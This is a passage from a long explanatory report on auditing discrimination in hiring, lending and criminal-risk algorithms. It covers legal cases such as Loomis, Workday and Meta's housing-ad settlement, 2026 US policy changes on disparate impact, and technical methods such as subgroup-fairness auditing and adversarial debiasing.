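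There is also no obvious correction for an auditor to demand. *Predicting Crime*, a replication of ProPublica's analysis, explores the trade-off between predictive value and error rates. A county could use a higher cutoff for Black defendants to reduce their false-positive rate, but that would treat people differently because of race. It would also leave more Black reoffenders unflagged, which could matter to their victims.

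### From bail to sentencing

ProPublica's data concerned release before trial, but the best-known legal ruling on COMPAS concerns sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin after the judge referred to his COMPAS scores. He argued that he could not contest a score whose formula was secret, and that using sex as a factor in the score was unlawful.

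The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016, two months after ProPublica's story. It held that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings whenever a presentence report includes a score. For example, judges must be told that the formula is secret and that some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

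The court cited ProPublica's analysis, so the journalists influenced a legal rule. But error rates for people awaiting trial in Florida do not show how COMPAS performs for people convicted in Wisconsin. The warning is only advice, and a judge who reads it does not learn how large any error might be or whether it affects the person being sentenced.

A study of sentencing in Virginia suggests that better scores might not help much either. The state gives judges a risk score, different from COMPAS, for people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes, but judges can disregard it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. But these changes did not clearly reduce reoffending, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

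Judges also regularly showed leniency to young defendants, whom the score rated as risky because of their age. This was not necessarily a mistake, since many judges consider young people less to blame for their crimes, while the score measures only the risk of reoffending.

Suppose an auditor gets a vendor to correct the scores of 100 defendants from high to low, and judges imprison 70% of people with high scores and 60% of otherwise similar people with low ones. With these invented numbers, the correction keeps only 10 of the 100 out of prison. Judges' discretion also limits the harm from a biased score, so ProPublica's error rates can't be used to tell how many people judges wrongly detained. To find out, an auditor would have to compare judges' decisions with and without the score.

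*Loomis* allowed Wisconsin judges to keep using COMPAS, and courts still sometimes used it in 2019, according to a re-examination of ProPublica's data that also credited ProPublica with helping to drive research on algorithmic fairness. Ten years after ProPublica's story, it is still unclear whether any court releases or sentences people differently because of it.

### Access, an agreed measure and leverage

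| | Upstart | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the model and borrowers' data, but no repayment records for rejected applicants | Scores and later arrests, but not the formula |
| Agreed measure | A threshold for investigating gaps, but none for an acceptable loss of accuracy | None |
| Leverage | A possible lawsuit and pressure from senators | Publicity and legal challenges by defendants |
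| Clearest change | New treatment of colleges and new testing procedures | Warnings to judges in Wisconsin |

Upstart's monitor had better access than ProPublica but could not run every test that ProPublica could. ProPublica could count false positives because many of the defendants whom COMPAS had flagged were free for long enough to reoffend. The monitor could not count the equivalent mistakes, which were rejected applicants who would have repaid. But only the monitor could build an alternative model and estimate the trade-offs. ProPublica could show a difference in error rates but could not test whether a different formula would reduce it.

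The critics' leverage over Upstart was greatest before they had access to the model. In the summer of 2020, they could still sue, and senators were urging the regulator to investigate. Within months, Upstart changed how it used education data. The critics then gave up the right to sue while their agreement with Upstart lasted, in return for a closer examination of the model. That examination found a possible way to approve more Black applicants, but by then the main penalty if Upstart refused to adopt it was the end of the agreement.

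The agreement also did not define its central measure, which was how much accuracy an alternative model could lose. Upstart had promised to adopt alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness". The parties could have agreed on a limit before anyone knew which models would meet it. Once the monitor had found Model 2, each side could see how a given limit would affect its own interests.

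## What the law lets an audit finding do

Upstart could refuse its monitor's recommendations because the worst likely consequence was a lawsuit that it might win. The fine $F$ was fixed in the inspection game, but under US law, what a company pays after a finding depends on whether a plaintiff can use a statistical gap to establish liability. In 2026 the federal government tried to make that much harder.

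### From a gap to liability

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban covers disparate impact. Duke Power had required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with the jobs, and both kept out Black workers. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. A disparate-impact case that gets past the early stages now has up to three steps.

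A hypothetical employer uses software that marks down applicants with gaps in their employment history. The software selects 120 of 400 men (30%) and 72 of 400 women (18%), an impact ratio of 0.6. A woman who sues must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The ratio alone does not show this, because the women may have applied for more competitive jobs. If she can rerun the model without the rule about gaps, and the women's rate rises to 27% while the men's stays at 30%, she has good evidence that the rule is responsible.

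The employer then loses unless it proves that the rule is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It might, for example, show that people with gaps in their work history tend to leave sooner.

If it can, the plaintiff still wins by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. For example, the software might predict departures just as well if it ignored gaps that ended more than five years ago.

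Most of the audits described so far, including the study of pymetrics's records, provide evidence only for the first step, but Upstart's monitor reached the third.

### The Justice Department's opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on the law. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026), it told the EEOC that the agency's disparate impact guidelines, including the source of the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. In its view, a disparity can still create liability, but only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

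The Office mainly argues that employers who fear liability for statistical gaps will make decisions by race to avoid those gaps. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court held that this violated the ban on disparate treatment, because the department had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate impact case. The Office reasons that the government may not pressure employers into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government itself from practicing.

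This concern is partly justified. In the earlier four-fifths example, an employer could reach the threshold by rejecting five women it had selected, which would wrong them without helping any man. But an employer can also respond by dropping a useless test, as *Griggs* required, without rejecting anyone because of race or sex.

The Office would change all three steps. Plaintiffs would have to plead specific facts showing that the practice caused the disparity before discovery gives them access to the employer's records. Employers would need only a rational business purpose, and courts would presume that requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. In the invented case, a plausible reason to worry about gaps in employment might be enough, without any data on who leaves. The plaintiff's alternative would have to work "just as well" after accounting for its cost.

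That last standard resembles Upstart's, which allowed no loss of accuracy. The opinion concerns jobs, not loans, but if the same standard were applied to lending, Model 2, the monitor's most promising alternative, would probably fail it.

If courts adopted this reading, audits would deter much less. Suppose, as before, that an employer gains 10 by discriminating and pays 50 if it loses in court, and that every audit of a discriminating employer leads to a lawsuit. The plaintiff has an 80% chance of proving causation. The employer has a 50% chance of justifying the practice, and if it does, the plaintiff has a 40% chance of proving an alternative. The plaintiff's overall chance of winning is

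$$0.8 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4) = 0.56$$

The employer then expects to pay 28 if audited, so auditing about 36% of employers is enough to deter discrimination. If the employer's chance of justifying the practice rose to 95% and the plaintiff's chance of proving an alternative fell to 10%, the plaintiff would win less than 12% of the time. The employer would then expect to pay about 6 if audited, and even auditing every employer would not deter discrimination.

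The opinion is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court wrote that good intent does not excuse a practice with discriminatory effects. The Office replies that the facts suggested intent, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. The Office also reads "business necessity" loosely, to include what is merely helpful.

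The opinion does not bind courts, and lawyers and labour economists told Bloomberg Government that it cannot protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement (*DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026). Its direct effect is on federal agencies, which had already dropped disparate impact enforcement after a presidential order in April 2025. The EEOC had earlier backed Mobley in the case against Workday. Legal scholars and attorneys see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

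Supporters such as the Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group, welcome the opinion as the end of a legal weapon for imposing diversity quotas. Consultants who test employers' practices are more cautious, and one adviser quoted by Bloomberg Government warns clients that the courts may not judge their current conduct until after President Trump leaves office. Even so, labour economists have noticed fewer new clients for broad bias audits in recent years. The opinion may therefore reduce auditing even if no court follows it.

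### The new federal rule on credit

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has gone further for lending. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. A rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 replaces this with a statement that the Act provides no such test. A lender still violates the regulation if it designs or applies a neutral-looking criterion as a proxy, intending to disadvantage a group. Under that standard, critics of how Upstart once grouped colleges would have to show the company's intent, not just the effect on graduates of historically Black colleges.

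The CFPB's main reason for the rule is that the regulation should match the statute's words. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that regulators and courts accepted disparate impact claims for 50 years, while Congress amended the Act several times without ruling them out. It adds that the Supreme Court had read similar language in *Griggs* to allow disparate impact claims, and that Senate and House reports cited that case as a model for credit.

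The CFPB is right that the old regulation relied on this legislative history rather than on explicit words in the Act, but *Griggs* did not rest on explicit words either. Courts will have to settle the question themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they should not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to strike the rule down, arguing that it contradicts the Act and that the CFPB failed to answer substantive comments. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart, is among the Alliance's lawyers.

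Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015. For personal loans like those on Upstart's platform, state law now matters more. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may be unlawful there. The same audit finding about a model could therefore lead to a penalty in some states but not others.

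The rule also restricts one possible remedy, special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Commercial lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes. Upstart's proposal to offer lower rates to some disadvantaged groups would be unlawful if it used any of these criteria.

### When a vendor counts as an employer

A finding about a hiring model is more useful if it leads to a penalty for the company that can change the model. Federal employment law mainly covers employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Lin agreed that the plaintiff, Mobley, had not adequately alleged that Workday finds workers for employers, as an employment agency does.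 But the statutes also count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. If employers let Workday's software reject candidates, they have delegated a traditional part of hiring, and Workday can be liable as their agent.

Lin tested the argument with a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, though its customers do not. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. So if agents could not be held liable, nobody would be liable for the vendor's intentional discrimination.

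Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, also saw no reason to treat software differently from people. She cited an earlier case in which an outside company ran retirement benefits for employers and used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. The court in that case had considered the job the employer handed over rather than how the company did it. Otherwise, Lin reasoned, the company could have escaped liability by selling employers a program that made the same calculations.

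In this ruling, the court decided only that Mobley's allegations were sufficient. Workday still argues that a court would have to decide for each job whether the company acted as an agent.

Lin has since let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed as well, in a June 22 ruling reported in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). Applicants outside California may also be able to use that law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Workday's liability under it would depend on the company's own conduct, not on whether its customers broke the law. Workday could therefore still face much of the same legal risk even if the Supreme Court narrowed Title VII.

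The age claims face a different problem, because federal courts disagree about whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Lin ruled in March 2026 that they can, but two federal appeals courts have held that they cannot, according to HR Dive. On July 6 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, so the question may stay open until much later in the case.

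The plaintiffs asked Lin on September 14 to certify the case as a class action. They cite a Workday witness's testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Few people would pay for an expert analysis of a hiring model to recover the value of one lost chance at a job. A class action could make the analysis worth paying for and would greatly increase what Workday could lose.

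### What a lawsuit can and cannot uncover

When Wright and colleagues checked employers in New York, they could not tell which ones used software that the law covered. Mobley's lawyers could get this kind of information through the court. In 2025 Judge Lin ordered Workday, over its objections, to list the customers that had enabled its AI features. Plaintiffs can also question witnesses under oath and subpoena evidence from employers that are not part of the case.

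The plaintiffs have had less success getting the data needed to measure discrimination. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains that Workday's standard contract makes each customer the owner of its data, so Workday did not have legal control of the records. The plaintiffs can still seek the records from the employers, but some employers that received subpoenas told them to ask Workday.

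Beeler also ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protects Workday's bias tests of its own software. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs objected that Workday had advertised its testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. Lin upheld the decision on June 24.

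A vendor can therefore test for discrimination, find it and keep the result from the people affected. But a company that cites favourable tests to defend itself in court risks having to disclose the data behind them, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers. Tests run to satisfy a regulator are also harder to keep secret. This may give companies a reason to do their most searching tests privately and submit only what the rules require.

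Beeler did order Workday to hand over the workforce reports it files with federal agencies, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff. The reports could help show whether Workday knew of disparities. But they cover only one of the more than 11,500 organisations that use its software, and they cannot replace records of who applied to the others and what happened to those applicants.

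The plaintiffs' lawyers also made little use of their powers at first. Lin wrote in January, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), that the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a customer list in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any outside party, and they seemed to have left whole sets of documents undownloaded for months. In Dewatripont and Tirole's theory, advocates search hard because they gain only if they win. These lawyers stood to gain a lot, but a search on this scale is expensive and they won't be paid for years, if at all.

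No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates, and the hearing in March 2027 concerns only whether the plaintiffs may sue together.

### Numerical targets for Meta's housing ads

Outside audits can contribute to more specific obligations, as a case about Facebook advertising shows. In 2019, researchers who bought ads on Facebook as ordinary customers found that the platform showed housing and job ads to audiences that differed by race and sex, even when the advertiser had not asked for this. The US housing department charged the company with discrimination the same year. In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, under the Fair Housing Act, and the two sides settled at once.

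Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed but a trivial sum for the company. The changes to its system mattered more. Meta agreed to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system to make the audience that saw a housing ad more like the audience eligible to see it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 62% of the views, the variance is 12 percentage points. The agreement set variance targets that covered most housing ads. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance to 10 points or less for 91.7% of those ads by sex and for 81% by estimated race or ethnicity. An independent reviewer checked its figures.

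This settlement solved some of the problems in the Upstart agreement. The parties agreed on a measure and a deadline, and the government could go back to court if Meta missed its targets, a power the 2019 researchers lacked.

The targets still did not guarantee that more people saw housing ads. The computer scientist Basileal Imana and colleagues later tested the new system by buying ads. They found that it reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement counted views rather than individuals, and Meta could meet the targets by showing an ad less often to the group that had been seeing it more. The researchers also built an alternative that reduced variance at a lower cost to advertisers.

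Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Unless a court extended that oversight, the settlement no longer requires Meta to meet the targets.

### Whether outsiders may test a system

Researchers who create fictitious accounts often break a website's terms of service, and some feared prosecution under the federal computer crime law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, DC, considered a plan to test job sites for discrimination with fake profiles. The researchers included Christo Wilson, who later led the audit that pymetrics paid for. The court concluded that breaking terms of service alone would not violate the computer crime law. It dismissed the case because the researchers therefore faced no threat of prosecution under that law. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, and a website can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

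### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act relies less on lawsuits. It classifies systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of these systems will have to examine training data for bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Deployers will have duties too, and those that assess creditworthiness must consider the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using a system.

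These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Companies that violate them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. For hiring and credit systems, the provider generally carries out the required assessment itself, without an outside auditor. The Act will give regulators access to records and the power to impose these fines, but a deployer's expected penalty will depend on how often regulators look beyond the provider's own assessment.

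## Classifiers trained to search for discrimination

A provider that has to assess its own system, as the EU's AI Act will require, can train a second model to help search for discrimination. The simplest such auditor is a classifier trained to find the group that a decision rule treats worst. Two methods published in 2018 run this kind of model while the decision rule is still in training, so its findings can change the rule before it is used on applicants.

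### A rule that looks equal by race and by sex

Suppose equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women apply to an employer, which accepts only the Black men and the White women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) use this rule in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* to show what an auditor misses by checking one trait at a time.

| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
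| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An employer can reject every Black woman and every White man and still have an impact ratio of 1 by race and by sex. An audit under New York's Local Law 144, which covers combinations of race and sex, would expose this rule but not a similar one based on age and disability. Checking each subgroup separately also becomes impractical as traits are added. Ten yes-or-no traits, each of which a subgroup can require, exclude or ignore, produce more than 59,000 subgroups.

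An auditor can't protect every conceivable group either, because any rule that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a family of subgroups in advance, such as all combinations of certain traits. They score each subgroup $g$ by its size and by how far its acceptance rate is from the overall rate:

$$\text{violation}(g) = \Pr[g] \times \left|\,\text{overall rate} - \text{rate in } g\,\right|$$

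A rule passes if no subgroup's violation exceeds a tolerance $\gamma$. For Black women in the example, the violation is $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$. The same formula works for false positives if the auditor counts only people whose true outcome is negative.

The formula includes size because rates in small groups are unreliable, but this gives small groups little protection. If an employer accepts 30% of applicants overall but nobody from a subgroup that makes up 2% of applicants, the violation is 0.006. A subgroup that makes up 20% of applicants and has a 25% acceptance rate scores 0.01, so the auditor would report the larger subgroup first.

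### Why the search is hard in theory

The auditor can train a classifier to predict the employer's decisions from protected traits alone, instead of scoring subgroups one by one. In the example, a classifier that uses only race, or only sex, is right half the time. One that predicts rejection for Black women and acceptance for everyone else is right 75% of the time, so the decisions must depend on some combination of the two traits.

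Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a subgroup with a fairness violation is equivalent to predicting a rule's decisions. If a rule accepts half of all applicants and a subgroup has a violation of $\gamma$, some classifier in the family can predict the decisions with an accuracy of at least $0.5 + \gamma$. Conversely, any classifier with that accuracy identifies a subgroup with a violation of at least $\gamma/2$.

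The auditor therefore needs only each applicant's protected traits and the decision, plus true outcomes if it is comparing error rates. It doesn't need access to the model or a list of its other inputs.

The prediction task is hard. Learning theorists call it weak agnostic learning, which means finding a classifier that does somewhat better than chance, even if no classifier in the family fits the data well. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can do this for every dataset, even with simple families. An efficient auditor is therefore not guaranteed to find the worst subgroup. Anyone can check the evidence for a violation it finds, but there may be a violation even when it finds none.

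The search stays hard even when traits follow a bell curve. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) showed this for subgroups made up of people whose weighted sum of traits exceeds a cutoff. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended the result to subgroups that always contain exactly half the population. No efficient auditor can be guaranteed to find a subgroup whose violation is even a small fraction of the worst one, provided that Learning With Errors, a problem from cryptography, is as hard as researchers assume.

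These are worst cases, and the search can be manageable in practice. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) searched ten US census datasets for subgroups defined by combinations of traits, such as Black women. The largest search covered more than five billion possible subgroups. The method almost always found the subgroup with the largest discrepancy within ten minutes, and the 13 exceptions were all on three datasets. The paper compared populations such as people who earn more than $50,000 and people who earn less, but the same search would work on accepted and rejected applicants. A Python toolkit, *humancompatible.detect* (2025), makes the method available to auditors.

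Němeček and colleagues also prove that the number of people an auditor needs to sample grows only in proportion to the number of traits. But the guarantee is loose. With 14 yes-or-no traits and samples of 10,000 accepted and 10,000 rejected applicants, an auditor can be 95% confident only that the largest true gap is no more than about 16 percentage points above the measured one.

### The game between a learner and an auditor

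Kearns and colleagues also use the auditor to train a fairer rule. They set up a zero-sum game in which a "learner" proposes decision rules and an "auditor" looks for subgroups that those rules treat badly. Each round has two steps:

1. The learner picks the rule with the lowest total of prediction errors and penalties for the subgroups the auditor has named so far.
2. The auditor examines the average of all the learner's rules to date and names the subgroup with the largest violation. If the violation exceeds $\gamma$, the auditor adds a penalty for that subgroup.

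The learner tries to minimise, and the auditor to maximise,

$$\text{error} + \sum_g \lambda_g\,\big(\text{violation}(g) - \gamma\big)$$

where $\lambda_g$ is the weight of the penalty for subgroup $g$. In the experiments the weights could add up to at most 10. With the full weight on a subgroup whose violation is 0.026, and a tolerance of 0.005, the penalty is 0.21. The learner would give up as much as 21 percentage points of accuracy to avoid that.

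At equilibrium, the learner has approximately the most accurate rule that keeps every subgroup within the tolerance. Kearns and colleagues prove that one version of the game reaches equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds if both players can solve their learning problems perfectly. They tested a simpler version that has weaker guarantees and uses ordinary linear regression in place of perfect learning.

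The result is a mixture of rules, and the deployer draws one at random for each applicant. Two identical applicants could therefore get different decisions, and an employer might struggle to explain the difference to the one it rejected.

### What the game achieved on real data

The first test used records on 1,994 US communities. The learner predicted which ones had high rates of violent crime. The auditor could combine 18 traits, mostly about racial make-up, to search for subgroups in which the learner wrongly labelled low-crime communities as violent unusually often or unusually rarely.

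In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) repeated this test and added three datasets about people.

| Prediction | Protected traits | Did the game settle? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High violent crime in a community | 18 | Yes | Worst violation found fell from 0.026 to under 0.005, while error rose from 12% to 16% |
| Passing the bar exam | 4 | Yes | Equalising each trait separately worked nearly as well |
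| A student's course performance | 5 | Less clearly | Violation fell to zero for about 2 points more error |
| Earning $50,000 or more | 3 | Not after about 180,000 rounds | Equalising each trait separately left much larger violations |

A violation of 0.026 could mean a 26-point difference in the false positive rate for a subgroup that makes up 10% of the data. In the crime data, the game could eliminate the violations it found, but only with an error rate of about 21%, compared with 30% for labelling every community as low-crime.

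On three of the four datasets, equalising false positives for each trait separately left subgroups much worse off than the game did. Nobody designed those rules to hide anything, so the pattern in the hiring example can arise by accident.

In a smaller version of the game, played on the crime data with two protected traits, the learner's first rule wrongly labelled mostly White communities as violent more often than mostly Black ones. By the seventh round the disparity had reversed, and by the thirteenth it had reversed again. The swings shrank, and after about 1,300 rounds the largest violation had fallen from 0.028 to less than 0.0028.

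With two traits, the researchers could confirm that figure by checking 400 subgroups that closely covered the possibilities. They could not do this with 18 traits, so the auditor may have missed subgroups with greater unfairness. They also measured fairness on the training data, and a rule could be less fair to new applicants.

### Training against an adversary

The other method from 2018 is adversarial debiasing. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models together. The predictor estimates an outcome, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000. The adversary uses that estimate to guess a protected trait, such as sex. If the estimate makes those guesses more accurate, it contains information about sex.

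Let $L_P$ be the predictor's loss, a measure of its mistakes, and $L_A$ the adversary's loss. Training changes the adversary to reduce $L_A$ and changes the predictor's weights, $W$, in the direction opposite to

$$\nabla_W L_P - \text{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P - \alpha\nabla_W L_A$$

The first term makes the predictor more accurate, and the last, weighted by $\alpha$, makes the adversary's task harder. Together, these two terms minimise $L_P - \alpha L_A$. The middle term removes any part of the first that would affect the adversary's loss, so the predictor can't gain accuracy by revealing the trait.

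If the best possible adversary at the end of training predicts sex no better than someone who knows only what share of people are women, the predictor's scores are independent of sex. An employer that used those scores would have an impact ratio of 1 at any cutoff. If the adversary is also given the true outcomes, the same result instead guarantees that men and women have equal false-positive and false-negative rates, the measures at issue in the COMPAS dispute.

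These guarantees depend on both models settling down, and on mathematical conditions that Zhang and colleagues concede most neural networks do not meet.

They tested the version for equal error rates on census records. Accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, but the published counts for the 16,281 people in the test show where the change came from:

| | Women, without adversary | Women, with adversary | Men, without adversary | Men, with adversary |
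|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners predicted to earn more | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners the model missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Everyone predicted to earn more | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

The model equalised the second row almost entirely by doing worse for men. It missed 222 more high-earning men than before and correctly identified only two more high-earning women. If a lender approved everyone the model predicted to earn more than $50,000, the impact ratio for women would rise from 0.32 to 0.54, still far below four-fifths. Equal error rates leave a large gap in approvals here because 30% of the men and 11% of the women were high earners.

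In a simulated example from the same paper, the predictor took the protected trait as an input, and training gave the trait a negative weight to cancel out a proxy for it. Scoring real applicants this way would legally amount to disparate treatment. However, the predictor doesn't have to use the trait as an input, because only the adversary's training requires it. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) uses an adversary to make small corrections to an existing model. The corrected model can then make decisions without access to anyone's protected traits.

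### What later work found

Zhang and colleagues warned that the training was "often touchy", and recent comparisons support this. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), adversarial debiasing left an average gap of 16.3 percentage points, give or take 7.5, between men's and women's rates on census income data. A newer method, which penalises dependence on sex directly, left a gap of 2.1 points and was more accurate. The researchers were promoting the newer method and may have tuned it more carefully, but such large variation in the results of adversarial debiasing would worry a deployer that had to meet a legal threshold.

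A model that defeats one adversary may not defeat another. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) used an adversary to remove protected traits from a model's internal representation of the data. The adversary got worse at its task during training, as intended, yet a new classifier trained afterwards could still recover the traits. A model may not use such information in its decisions, but an outside auditor should still train its own classifier rather than rely on the deployer's.

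*FairITR* (2026) extends the method to rules that choose among several treatments for each person. It proves that the choices are independent of the protected trait at the game's global optimum, but this again leaves open whether training will reach that optimum.

### The deployer writes the rules of the game

In some ways the trained auditor is better than any in the inspection game, because it examines every rule the learner proposes, penalties follow automatically, and job offers can't influence it. But the deployer, or a vendor working for it, chooses which subgroups count, how large the tolerance and the penalties are, and when to stop. In the crime data, the worst violation the auditor found without any constraint was 0.026, so a tolerance of 0.03 would never have triggered a penalty. A deployer that chose 0.03 could truthfully advertise that it had trained its model against an auditor,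 even though the auditor had no effect on the model.

Someone who wants a fair model has built a classifier that searches for discrimination into the training. The method can then constrain the model's decisions, which many of the human auditors described earlier failed to do. However, it constrains them only as far as the deployer wants.

Companies do adopt a related method when it serves their own aims. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that searches for subgroups whose predicted probabilities don't match actual outcomes, and corrects them. Meta uses it in hundreds of models. On one internal platform, it improved a standard measure of prediction quality for 89% of more than 120 models. The researchers argue that earlier methods of this kind attracted little interest from industry partly because they could make predictions worse. However, accurate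 probabilities for every subgroup don't imply equal selection rates, so this success gives little indication of whether companies would accept a constraint that makes their predictions less accurate.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) describes a bias bounty in which anyone can submit a subgroup and a model that predicts better for it. If a check confirms the improvement, the deployed model automatically uses the new predictions for that subgroup. *Diversified Ensembling* (2024), which reports an experiment with crowdsourced submissions, explains how the scheme handles overlapping groups. If a later fix harms a subgroup that an earlier one helped, the model reverts to its best earlier version for that subgroup.

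Even if these outsiders were hostile to the deployer, their findings would change its model. But the deployer has to agree to run the scheme, and the scheme corrects only inaccurate predictions, so it would not change an accurate score that selects few women.

### Imposing the method on an unwilling deployer

A regulator or court would have to take the choices about subgroups, tolerance and penalties away from the deployer. Meta's settlement over housing ads came close to this, but Upstart's agreement did not.

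The auditor would also need to know people's protected traits, which many deployers don't collect. It could estimate race, as Upstart's monitor did, but errors in the estimates hide part of the gap between groups. Suppose a lender approves 50% of one group and 30% of another of equal size, and the auditor assigns 80% of each group correctly. If its mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions, it will measure approval rates of 46% and 34%. The 20-point gap would look like 12 points, so the lender would pass a test that allows a gap of 15 points. Combinations of traits are even harder to estimate, because an error in any one trait puts a person in the wrong subgroup.

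Even when the auditor has accurate data on people's traits, the deployer may control which records the auditor sees. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies a case in which a deployer with an unfair model picks a sample of its data to make the impact ratio look acceptable. As a remedy, it considers a supervisory authority that has the full dataset and can check whether the sample is representative.

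Some deployers object to audits mainly because they fear someone will copy their model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes an exchange in which the auditor presents people from different groups, and the model's owner identifies the pair with the largest disparity. The auditor learns about gaps between groups without seeing the scores. But an unwilling owner could answer falsely, and the auditor would still have to verify which model was in use.

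Both methods from 2018 also require control over training, which an employer that buys its software from a vendor doesn't have. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) leaves the original model untouched and trains a second one to adjust its scores. The adjustments have to stay small while making the protected trait hard to predict. This did about as well as ordinary adversarial debiasing on three standard datasets, including ProPublica's COMPAS data. An employer or a court-appointed monitor could in principle adjust a vendor's scores this way without the vendor's help.

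Adjusting finished scores can satisfy a fairness measure and still hurt people, as *Fairness Theatre* (2026) found with software that universities buy to identify struggling students. One method brought the rates at which the software labelled successful men and women "on track" to within the required 5 percentage points of each other. But it did this by giving nearly everyone that label, including most struggling students, who would therefore never have appeared on their advisers' screens. The share of struggling women labelled "on track" rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%.

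## Language models as auditors

A trained classifier can search for discrimination only in a dataset of traits and decisions. A language model can also write test applications, submit them, read the replies and explain what it found, so it could do much of a human auditor's work. The table compares classifiers and language models on the conditions that economic theory suggests matter.

| | Human auditor | Language model | Basis for the comparison |
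|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a test | High (up to $1.75 million for Upstart's monitoring) | A few dollars, if it has access | Tested on public models |
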